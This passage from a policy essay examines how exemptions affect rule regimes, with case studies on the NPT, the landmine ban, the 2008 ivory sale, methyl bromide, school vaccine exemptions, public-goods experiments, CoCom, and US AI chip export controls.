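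Members review the treaty roughly every five years. The spring 2026 conference in New York ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue, this time Iran. Israel, which never joined the treaty, and the United States, one of the five exempt states, had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, told Chernenko (2026), in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, that the failure was partly due to Israeli and American actions.

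Regional quarrels, rather than the disarmament promise, have wrecked these conferences, which suggests that resentment of the five's privilege is not destroying the treaty. Members still resent that privilege. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that six months after the conference they were divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses. But the treaty remains in force without an agreed document, and no tenth state has built a bomb.

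### The exception that the landmine treaty refused

The first modern rules on landmines, set out in a 1980 protocol, allowed armies to lay mines near towns if the minefields were marked or fenced, or if the mines were close to a military target. Many armies ignored the protocol, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Governments tightened the rules in 1996, but campaigners and many governments wanted a ban.

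During the 1997 negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help guard the border with the North. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines everywhere, though its definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines, including those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. In Scharre and Lamberth's view, the drafters understood that a complete prohibition would do more to stigmatize the weapon, so they put the complications in the treaty's detailed provisions.

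By 2022, 164 countries had joined the treaty, and they have destroyed more than 53 million mines. The ban also affected countries that had not joined. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* reports that 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made landmines had stopped, and that in 2014 the United States limited its own use of them to the Korean peninsula. In effect, the United States gave itself the exemption that the treaty's negotiators had refused to include. President Trump canceled that policy in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

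In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and by February 2026 all five had left. They all border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Finland and Poland had been among the last European countries to join, in 2012. Lithuania also left the treaty on cluster munitions.

The treaty gave Russia no special permission, so no exemption caused these departures. They still fit the reciprocity argument, since a state that fears invasion has little reason to give up a weapon that its likely attacker uses. An exemption for marked minefields on a threatened border might have kept all five in the treaty and perhaps brought in the United States. But it would also have suited India, Pakistan and both Koreas, and armies had already shown under the 1980 protocol that a duty to mark minefields could have little effect.

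*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses the 1996 landmine rules to argue that regulating a weapon can work better than banning it. The United States, China and Russia all accepted those rules and none joined the landmine ban, which supports this view. But Russian forces still used at least seven types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine in the first months of the 2022 invasion.

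The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts some members from its ban on nuclear weapons, has lost one member in more than fifty years. The landmine treaty, whose negotiators refused to include an exemption, lost five within a few months. But this difference may have nothing to do with exemptions, because leaving the nuclear treaty can bring sanctions or even an attack, while leaving the landmine treaty brings little more than criticism.

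### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Crootof's appendix reviews nine kinds of weapons and warfare, and the article draws eight traits of a successful ban from them. With so few cases and so many traits, the traits could explain almost any pattern of successes and failures. Scharre and Lamberth have more cases, but these are not independent. Seven of their 44 rows are rules on poison and gas, and they argue that later bans on these weapons built on earlier ones. One old taboo may therefore account for several of the successes.

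The verdicts are also open to dispute. Crootof asks whether to judge a ban by how many states join, whether the main producers are among them, how well they comply, or how much stigma the weapon acquires, and the choice affects the count. In their table, Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as generally successful, but in their text they call the record mixed. If these two are counted as not having held, the number of partial bans that held, in the last line of the count, falls from 9 of 18 to 7. The table also has three partial rules with mixed or limited success, those on incendiary weapons, missile exports and arms exports. If these are counted as having held, the number rises to 12. So partial bans held in between 39 and 67 percent of cases, depending on how these five are judged.

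The selection effect is harder to deal with, because nobody can rerun the negotiations. Watts concedes that political, cultural and religious factors may matter more than the weapon itself, and that timing and personalities can decide whether a rule comes about. Gas and bombing in the Second World War come closest to a fair comparison, but the generals expected much more from bombers than from gas.

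People who use nuclear history to decide how to govern AI face the same difficulty with even fewer cases. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do this, some of which warn that nuclear history is a single case with no counterfactual and that the surviving record may be biased. Critics add that private companies develop AI, that software is hard to inspect, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz answers that the comparison can still be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people recognize approaches that will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

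One difference in Hatz's review, that AI models are harder to track than nuclear material, matters a great deal for exemptions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on inspectors tracking uranium and plutonium, and some researchers hope to control advanced computer chips in a similar way. But a thief can copy the file containing a trained AI model, and the company that trained it may not notice. An exemption for a few trusted developers would therefore be more vulnerable to leaks than the treaty's exemption for five nuclear states has been.

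## Measured effects of exemptions in trade, health and behavioural experiments

Arms treaties are few, and nobody counts breaches of them consistently from year to year. Park rangers, customs officers and schools do keep yearly counts of forbidden conduct, so researchers can compare its frequency before and after an exemption begins or ends.

### The ivory sale of 2008

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned the international ivory trade in 1989. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe won permission for limited sales in 1997 by arguing that their herds were healthy and that the sales would pay for conservation (Burn, Underwood and Blanc, 2011, *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants*). They sold ivory to Japan in 1999. In July 2008 CITES approved China as a second buyer. That autumn the three countries and South Africa auctioned 62 tons to China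 and 45 tons to Japan, while the ban still applied to everyone else. The ivory came from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed for animal control.

Supporters expected legal ivory to push poached ivory out of the market. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, work out when it would. Suppose that for each dollar the black-market price falls, poachers supply *s* kilograms less and black-market customers buy *d* kilograms more. If buyers of legal ivory leave the black market, 100 kilograms of legal ivory reduce sales of poached ivory by 100 × *s*/(*s* + *d*) kilograms, or 50 kilograms when *s* and *d* are equal.

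Two other effects of legal sales tend to increase poaching. Legal sales can bring new buyers to the black market by making ivory respectable again or by confusing customers about which pieces are legal. They can also hide smuggled goods. Chinese dealers, for instance, sold legal carvings without their photo identity cards, then used the cards for carvings made from smuggled tusks. When *s* and *d* are equal, poaching rises if the two effects together add more than one kilogram of illegal demand and supply for each kilogram sold legally.

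Nobody had counted poached elephants before the 1999 sale, so researchers could not measure its effect. CITES then set up a monitoring program at 79 sites in Africa and Asia, where field workers record the carcasses they find and judge whether poachers killed the animal. Researchers use the poached share of all carcasses because a larger herd or more patrolling raises both the poached count and the total.

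Hsiang and Sekar analyzed 562 yearly records from 77 sites between 2003 and 2013. After they adjusted for fixed differences between sites, the average share of elephant deaths caused by poaching was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from 2008 on. The jump in 2008 was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.05. At a typical site, that jump meant an increase from about 7 poached elephants to about 11.6, or 66 percent, while other deaths went from 13.6 to 13.1. Seizures of smuggled ivory in African countries rose by about 71 percent starting in 2009, the earliest year in which many newly poached tusks could have reached a port. Chinese sales of gold, jewelry and diamonds did not jump in 2008, and neither did the available counts of poached rhinos, tigers and leopards.

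The statisticians who advise CITES on this monitoring, the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group (2016), rejected the study because it gave a site with two carcasses as much weight as a site with hundreds. When sites are weighted by carcasses, the poached share rises steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, and does not jump in 2008. Burn, Underwood and Blanc had already found that the share was flat from 2003 to 2006 and then rose, starting before the sale. Fiona Underwood is also a member of the advisory group. The group added that the financial crisis, cheaper shipping or a new moratorium on further sales could have had the same effect as the sale.

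In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma split the data by site size and found the jump in the poached share of carcasses only at small sites. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can move that share from a third to two thirds. Reclassifying seven carcasses from 2008 as natural deaths was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. A large European grant for the monitoring program may also have changed how rangers classified carcasses at about that time.

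Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, replied that weighting each site by its average number of carcasses over the whole period gives a jump of 0.128, against 0.129 without weights. They reasonably refused to weight by each year's count, because poaching itself produces carcasses and bad years would then count for more. They also found a similar jump at sites of nearly every size, which contradicts Do and colleagues, who used the same data but a different model. The advisory group cited a reanalysis against them, *a statistically robust method for analyzing illegal elephant poaching* by the blogger faustusnotes (2016), but it also found that the poached share rose after the sale, by 25 percent.

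CITES announced the sale in July, but the public data are annual, so the 2008 count probably includes some elephants that died before anyone knew of it, and weighting cannot correct for that. Monthly figures might settle the question, but CITES would not release them. Ivory prices are another difficulty, because Do and colleagues found no marked change in the price of raw ivory in Africa or China in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar had argued that prices can stay flat when new demand raises them and easier smuggling lowers them. That could explain the Chinese prices, but either change should have led traders to offer African poachers more for each tusk.

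A selection effect is also possible. Underwood, Burn and Milliken (2013), in *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade*, attribute the growth in smuggling mainly to rising demand in China and Thailand. If Chinese demand was already rising, it could have led China to ask for the exemption and poachers to kill more elephants. With one sale and one world market, there is no comparison group to separate the effect of the sale from that of rising demand. The dispute continued in 2018, when Biggs, Smith and colleagues, including Underwood, denied in *Response* that the evidence for ivory trade bans was unequivocal.

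None of these analyses found the lasting fall in poaching that supporters of the sale had promised, and the exemption did not widen afterward. China closed its own legal ivory market at the end of 2017. Steynberg and Smit, in *CITES votes no to Namibia's ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*, report that in late 2025, 81 countries voted against another sale, 22 voted for it and 14 abstained. According to the Mail & Guardian, both 2008 buyers supported the proposal, so the exempt users did lobby for more, as critics of exemptions expect, but they were outvoted.

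The study measures leakage and new demand together and cannot separate them. The leakage effect applies to any goods whose legal and illegal versions look the same, such as tear gas grenades, which police and armies can both store. The demand effect depends on shame among private customers and probably matters much less when the buyer is a defense ministry.

### One chemical, two exemptions

Methyl bromide kills pests in soil, grain stores and shipping containers, but it also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. Exemptions for two kinds of use remained after those dates. Governments could request a critical-use exemption each year for growers or millers who had no workable substitute. Quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which keeps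 pests from crossing borders in traded goods, needed no yearly request and had no cap.

*Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the Protocol's technical panel, TEAP, lists the tonnages the parties approved for critical uses. The 2025 figure comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
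|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | not yet banned |
| 2007 | 9,161 | not yet banned |
| 2009 | 5,255 | not yet banned |
| 2011 | 2,343 | not yet banned |
| 2013 | 611 | not yet banned |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2016 | 270 | 388 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The exemption was generous at first. The United States received 9,553 tonnes for 2005, more than half of the total, while American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock. The total for all countries then shrank every year except two. It rose from 484 to 745 tonnes in 2015, when the ban began to apply to developing countries and some of them started using the exemption, and from 44 to 53 tonnes in 2023, when South Africa received 19 tonnes after none the year before.

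To get an exemption for methyl bromide, a government had to show each year that its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks could not meet the need. A committee of specialists started from the amount last approved and recommended less where it found a substitute. The parties had also agreed to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances. Canada made the last request, for 2.85 tonnes to fumigate the soil of a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. That June, Canada's pesticide regulator canceled the use of methyl bromide for soil fumigation with immediate effect but allowed quarantine use to continue, as Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

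Almost all remaining methyl bromide use is for quarantine. TEAP says countries have phased out the 62,000 tonnes a year they once used for everything else. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) puts the reduction across all uses, including quarantine, at over 85 percent. Together, these figures imply that quarantine still takes somewhat under 11,000 tonnes a year. Quarantine use has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year for about two decades.

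Part of the difference is that the chemical is harder to replace in some exempt uses. An importing country often specifies the treatment, so the exporter cannot choose another, and one surviving beetle can start an infestation that destroys a forest. But pre-shipment treatment makes up about 35 percent of the exempt use, and TEAP says that alternatives exist for most of it. Pre-shipment treatment uses roughly 3,500 tonnes, more than all the critical uses that developed countries had approved for 2011. Growers who had to justify their use each year gave up the chemical when a substitute appeared, while exporters, who did not have to justify theirs, have kept using it.

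It is also unclear what the uncapped exemption covers. Some countries count soil fumigation in plant nurseries as quarantine, and TEAP planned to review whether this was technically justified. Some governments are unsure whether the stocks they hold are for exempt or banned uses, and the committee thinks that unreported stocks for banned uses may total about 1,000 tonnes.

An expiry date doesn't limit an exemption if officials already plan to extend it. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency created its quarantine exemption as a temporary measure until the end of 2002. It announced in the same notice that it intended to extend the exemption, and it later did so.

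This comparison is more informative about states and firms than any other measurement here, because governments requested the exemptions and companies did the fumigating. But it covers only one chemical, and the uses it compares differ in more than the paperwork they required. Rich countries also paid for much of the developing countries' switch away from methyl bromide. The committee's specialists could test a claim that strawberries needed the chemical, but no committee can test a general's claim to need a weapon in the same way.

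### School vaccines and the ease of opting out

Every American state requires certain vaccines for school entry and exempts children with a medical reason. Most also exempt children whose parents object on religious grounds, and some accept any personal belief. In *Nonmedical Exemptions to School Immunization Requirements* (2006), Saad Omer and colleagues compared states by the reasons they accepted and how hard it was for parents to get an exemption. In the easiest states, parents only had to sign a form.

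Between 1991 and 2004, the average vaccine exemption rate rose from 0.99 to 2.54 percent in states that accepted personal beliefs as grounds, and from 1.26 to 2.51 percent in states with easy exemption procedures. It did not change significantly in states that accepted only religious reasons or made exemptions harder to get. Whooping cough was about 50 percent more common among children and teenagers in states with easy procedures, after adjusting for other differences between states.

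Selection may again explain the differences between states. A state with many skeptical parents is likely to elect legislators who make opting out easy, and its parents might have refused vaccines under any rule. Evidence from states that changed their rules reduces this problem because it compares the same parents under both rules.

In 2014 California began to require parents who claimed a personal-belief exemption from school vaccination to get a health worker's signature, and the exemption rate among children starting kindergarten fell from 3.1 to 2.5 percent in one year. After measles spread from Disneyland in the winter of 2014 to 2015, the legislature abolished all nonmedical exemptions, starting with the 2016 school year. Nyathi and colleagues (2019) compared California with a weighted mix of other states built to resemble it. They estimated that abolishing the exemptions raised measles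 vaccination by 3.3 percentage points and lowered nonmedical exemptions by 2.4 points, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points.

That last figure shows people switching to the remaining exemption. The share of kindergartners with a medical exemption rose from 0.2 percent before the change to 0.9 percent by 2018, and Delamater and colleagues (2017) found that the early increase was largest in counties where personal-belief exemptions had been most common. Some doctors wrote exemption letters for almost anyone who paid. In 2019 the legislature gave state officials the power to review the letters, and the share fell. New York abolished its religious exemption, which about 26,000 pupils were using, in the same year, also during a measles outbreak.

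In both states, visible harm led voters and legislators to close an exemption, but exemptions have become more common nationally. In the 2024 school year, 3.6 percent of American kindergartners had an exemption of some kind, the highest rate on record. Most of the growth has come under rules that legislators did not change. An exemption can erode a requirement even if nobody widens it, as more people discover that they qualify.

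Courts in Mississippi have relied on equality both to remove and to add exemptions from school vaccination. In 1979 the state's supreme court struck down the religious exemption because it excused some children from a duty that still applied to the children of nonreligious parents. In 2023 religious parents argued in federal court that a state that excuses children for medical reasons cannot refuse to consider religious ones, and the judge ordered Mississippi to let parents apply for religious exemptions. The medical exemption, which hardly anyone opposes, thus helped to bring in a contested one.

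The studies of parents isolate the effect of how much effort it takes to claim an exemption. Thousands of parents independently choose between filling out a form and vaccinating their child. The finding should apply best to rules that let many firms certify their own eligibility, and less well to arms treaties, which governments do not leave through thousands of separate decisions. Under self-certification, a small change in paperwork may matter more than the wording of the exemption.

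### An adviser's drive to Durham

Researchers did not measure resentment in any of these cases, but the British lockdown of 2020 gave them an unplanned chance to do so. On 22 May newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven some 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown with his small child and his wife, who had been ill. Cummings said the rules allowed for exceptional circumstances when parents could not look after young children, and the prime minister kept him in his job. The government considered the trip covered by a purpose exemption open to anyone, but many people saw it as a privilege for the powerful.

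For *The Cummings effect* (2020), Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright used 220,755 responses from 40,597 people to an online survey they were already running on life in the pandemic. Between 24 April and 11 June, respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the epidemic from 1 to 7. Confidence in England fell sharply between 22 and 25 May and had not recovered when the study ended. There was no such fall in Scotland and Wales, where people rated their own governments.

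The study is persuasive because it compares England with Scotland and Wales, but the comparison is imperfect. England had started to loosen its lockdown earlier in May while the other two kept theirs tighter, so the countries were already diverging. The respondents were also volunteers, not a random sample. The evidence on compliance has a larger weakness, because compliance was self-reported and had been slipping before the story broke, as it does in any long lockdown. The study is therefore good evidence that favoritism reduces trust in a government, but much weaker evidence that it makes people break the rule.

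Cummings had also helped to make the rules. People do not usually feel cheated when they learn that a nurse may travel and they may not. Among states, the nearest equivalent to Cummings is a nuclear power that keeps its own bombs and judges other countries' programs. An exempt state with no part in enforcement would probably provoke less anger.

### Players who need not pay

Laboratory games remove most of these complications. In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and can keep it or put it in a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among all players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by keeping the money while the others contribute. Suppose each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared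 with 20 if nobody contributes.

If one player is exempt, the other three contribute 60 tokens in total and get 24 each, which is still better than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed, while the exempt player ends up with 44. Purely selfish players should accept this if the alternative is no cooperation. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players chose whether to join an organization that would force its members to contribute, and the members then voted on whether to put it into effect. Members often refused when someone had stayed outside, even though they would have gained from it. The organizations they did set up mostly included everyone.

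This is the clearest evidence that people will reject a profitable rule because it exempts somebody. But people do not always reject unequal duties. Kube and colleagues (2015) gave players different benefits from cooperation and required unanimous consent for any rule. Players often voted down rules that imposed the same duties on everybody, because those rules did not account for who gained more. An exemption that matches a real difference can therefore make a rule acceptable. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out methyl bromide, and they joined it.

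Letting players pay to fine those who contribute little usually raises contributions. Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) varied who could punish whom, leaving some players out of reach of others. Contributions changed significantly with the pattern, which mattered more than the total amount of punishment available. Yet Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) gave some players much stronger fines than others and found that groups cooperated as well as when everyone's fines were equally strong on average. The weaker players could still fine the stronger ones, so immunity from punishment, rather than unequal power to punish, may be what reduces cooperation.

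Most subjects in these games are university students who play anonymously for about an hour for small sums. A government has to answer to voters, knows exactly who is exempt, and may lose a war if it withdraws out of resentment. Higher stakes should make states more willing than students to accept an unfair bargain. The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this, since nearly all its members have stayed despite half a century of complaints about the five exempt states.

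### What voters will tolerate

Survey experiments come a little closer to politics because they ask citizens about treaties. Researchers describe randomly varied versions of an agreement to different people and compare their answers. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) did this with climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support was higher when more countries took part and when the costs followed a recognizable principle of fairness. Dividing the burden unequally for a good reason did not lower support.

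People are also less vindictive than laboratory experiments suggest. Tingley and Tomz (2014) asked citizens of the United States and 25 other countries whether their own country should cut its fossil fuel use only if others did. Few favoured this, and many more wanted to keep cutting and to sanction the polluters. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) told Americans and Chinese that other countries were failing to meet their promises under the Paris climate agreement, and this did little to reduce support for their own country's participation. These results may understate how much people would retaliate in other areas, because a country that cuts emissions alone does not leave itself open to attack.

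Double standards can weaken public support for enforcement. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) showed Americans a criticism their government had made of another country, and showed some of them a reply that the United States had done the same. The reply reduced support for the American position and for sanctions to back it up. The effect was largest when the American misdeed was similar and recent, and it did not depend on whether the reply came from a friendly or a hostile country.

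Taken with the climate surveys, this suggests that citizens who notice an exemption keep following the rule themselves but become less willing to punish others who break it. Percy and Sandholtz would find that reassuring, since the norm survives. But a ban on weapons or dangerous exports depends on governments that are willing to make some sacrifice to enforce it. It is uncertain how much voters' opinions constrain those governments, because most people never hear about an export license or a treaty waiver, and the officials and companies that do usually have a stake in it.

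## Export controls and their exceptions for chosen buyers

Export licensing officials record each request and whether they granted it. Governments keep most of these records secret, but legislators and historians have published enough to show who received exceptions and what followed. The best-documented cases are the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and American controls on advanced chips.

### How an export ban with exceptions works

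The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a control list of goods and technologies with military uses. Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item depends on where it is going, who will use it and what for. For some countries, officials apply a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse a license unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. The bureau also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of firms that exporters need a license to supply, even with goods that other firms in the same country can buy freely.

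A license exception lets any exporter who meets its written conditions ship controlled goods without applying for a license. Validated end user status lets suppliers ship listed goods without separate licenses to a particular company or factory that officials have checked in advance. Both are exemptions in the sense used here. A single license is not, though a long run of approvals may have much the same effect. Selling a chip just below a performance threshold does not involve an exemption either, because the rules never prohibited the sale.

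### The Paris committee

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950, and by 1953 its members were the United States and 14 allies. Without a treaty, they kept a common list of goods that they would not sell to communist countries. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item, such as a computer for a Soviet factory, asked its own government, which took the request to the committee, where every member had to agree. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published four years of results from these requests in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979).

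| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | American requests | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 567 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 798 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 457 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 419 | 0 |

The committee approved 98 percent of the requests it decided. The others were still pending or had been withdrawn. The United States had the strictest export rules of any member, yet it submitted about 42 percent of all requests and had none refused. It was also the member that objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, while American prices rose by about 80 percent. Computers made up 23 percent of that value in 1971 and 63 percent in 1977.

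Committee rules called for an answer to exception requests within 18 days, but the Americans regularly missed the deadline, so European firms suspected them of holding up competitors. French officials complained that members blocked sales of any technology they did not yet have themselves and stopped objecting once they did. Americans suspected the Europeans and Japanese of selling controlled goods without asking permission. A National Academies panel, in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, later looked for evidence that the United States used the process for commercial advantage, and found none. American firms led the world in computers, the goods most often on the list, so they had more reason to request exceptions.

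This is about as clear an example of resentment over unequal treatment as any on record, but the committee survived it. Members could override a refusal by citing national interest, and a State Department official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years. Quiet evasion was probably more common, but nobody could measure it.

There is a good argument that the exceptions held CoCom together, because its members would not have accepted a voluntary embargo without them. The Battle Act, an American law of 1951, threatened to cut off aid to any ally that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. When Washington agreed to an exception, the president had grounds not to punish the ally. The embargo list shrank after the Korean War, from 265 items to 170 within five months of 1954, but it stayed near 150 from the mid-1960s to 1976 while exceptions multiplied. West German officials told the Office of Technology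 Assessment that the committee would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it formal.

The exceptions also turned out to be reversible. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the committee's members agreed to request none for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, describe how Washington then put money and diplomatic pressure into reviving the committee, which had become partly dormant. One trigger was evidence that trucks carrying troops into Afghanistan came from a Soviet factory that Western companies had legally sold and built.

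The most notorious leak happened during the years without exceptions. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false paperwork to illegally sell the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, without needing an exemption. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and a push to loosen American controls stopped.

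### Computers for China

The controls on China are a better example of erosion. In 1968 the American delegate to CoCom said that no computer on the control list should be exported there. By 1976 the United States had allowed the export of the Cyber 172, a far larger machine than any that capitalist companies had sold to China before. Gong (2025) traces this change in *Computers for China*, using archives in several countries.

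In September 1975 American officials refused to let Burroughs sell China a B-7700 computer, which had many possible uses. The Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated, but its French seller said the buyer would use it only to process data from offshore oil surveys. France pressed for a decision, and the Commerce Department first asked for a promise that the machine would stay on oil work for at least three years. It settled for a technician who would be on site for 18 months but not have unrestricted access to the computer, and a letter from the Chinese importer in place of the formal statement that Soviet buyers had to sign. Other requests followed, and when West Germany asked in 1978 to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities, Japan agreed reluctantly because it had no compelling reason to object.

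Gong argues that this mixture of rivalry and cooperation wore down the controls, and the sequence does look like a precedent effect, but American aims had also changed. Nixon had lifted the general embargo on China in 1971 to win the country over as a counterweight to Moscow, and senior officials described the Cyber sale as a gesture of support to the new leaders after Mao's death. By then the United States no longer wanted to stop everything the 1968 ban was meant to stop. CoCom closed in March 1994, after the bloc it targeted had ceased to exist.

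### Chips built to pass under the line

In October 2022 the United States barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The exchange speed matters when thousands of chips train one model.

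Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had a version below the line within weeks.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licensed only, from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | licensed only, from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
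| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free until April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | case-by-case licenses from January 2026 |

The A800 and H800 kept the full processing score and reduced only link speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model that made it famous. In October 2023 officials dropped the link test and added one for processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then released the H20, whose score was just under 2,400, the control threshold for a chip of its size. Its fast memory still made it good at running trained models.

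Schelling's point about differences of degree largely applies here. A ban on all AI chips would have been a clear line, but no government would have drawn it, since phones and game consoles contain such chips too. Engineers have an incentive to design chips that fall just below any numerical threshold. A fixed threshold does have the advantage of becoming stricter each year as the best chips pull further ahead of it, but only if nobody raises it.

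### Suppliers, foreign factories and the tiered rule

The United States put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, but continued to license sales to both. According to totals released by members of Congress, between November 2020 and April 2021 officials approved 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. They granted 69 percent of the Huawei applications and more than 90 percent of those for SMIC. The dollar values are upper limits, because companies often ship much less than a license allows.

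Officials defended many of the SMIC licenses by saying the equipment was for older kinds of chip. But much of that equipment can also make advanced chips, with more steps and more waste, and in 2023 a phone went on sale with a 7-nanometer Huawei processor that SMIC had made. An exemption granted for one purpose had served another within a single factory. The Commerce Department later narrowed the Huawei licenses, and in May 2024 it revoked those that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei for laptops and phones.

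The 2022 rules also restricted chipmaking equipment for plants in China, including those owned by companies from American allies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan received one-year permits, and the Korean firms then became validated end users, a status with no expiry date. In August 2025 the bureau announced that it would end this status on December 31 and would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade. The companies then received annual approvals for 2026. An exemption that had needed no justification must now be requested each year, like the exemptions for methyl bromide.

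In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule that sorted the world into tiers. Eighteen allies could buy American AI chips without limit, most other countries faced caps, and China and other states under arms embargoes could get almost nothing. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, after chipmakers and middle-tier governments had objected. Companies would have had to comply two days later, so the unequal limits were never tested.

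According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

### Sales for a share of the revenue

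The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from such sales. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's processing score is nearly seven times the H20's. Huang had told reporters earlier that month that China would not accept degraded chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*.

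The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia's H200 chips went from factories in Taiwan through the United States, where the government could collect its 25 percent share as an import tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A government that collects a share of each exempt sale has its own reason to approve the next one, a motive that theories of lobbying by exempt users leave out.

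The formal rule, issued in January 2026, moved chips with a score below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. China could receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers had bought. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) lists further conditions, such as independent testing in the United States and screening procedures at the Chinese buyer.

Within days, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to give Congress more control over such sales, Roll Call (2026) reported. But according to Tom's Hardware, the bill would have written into law the limits that let firms ship H20-class chips without a license to buyers not on a blacklist. Nine months earlier, officials had thought the H20 dangerous enough to block, and now even the critics' bill used it as the baseline. This is the best evidence for a precedent effect in the chip record.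 It meets the test of an earlier refusal, although the private reasons of those involved are unknown.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to speed up license approvals. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the license records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that officials approved the sales of these Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, and that the buyers included companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

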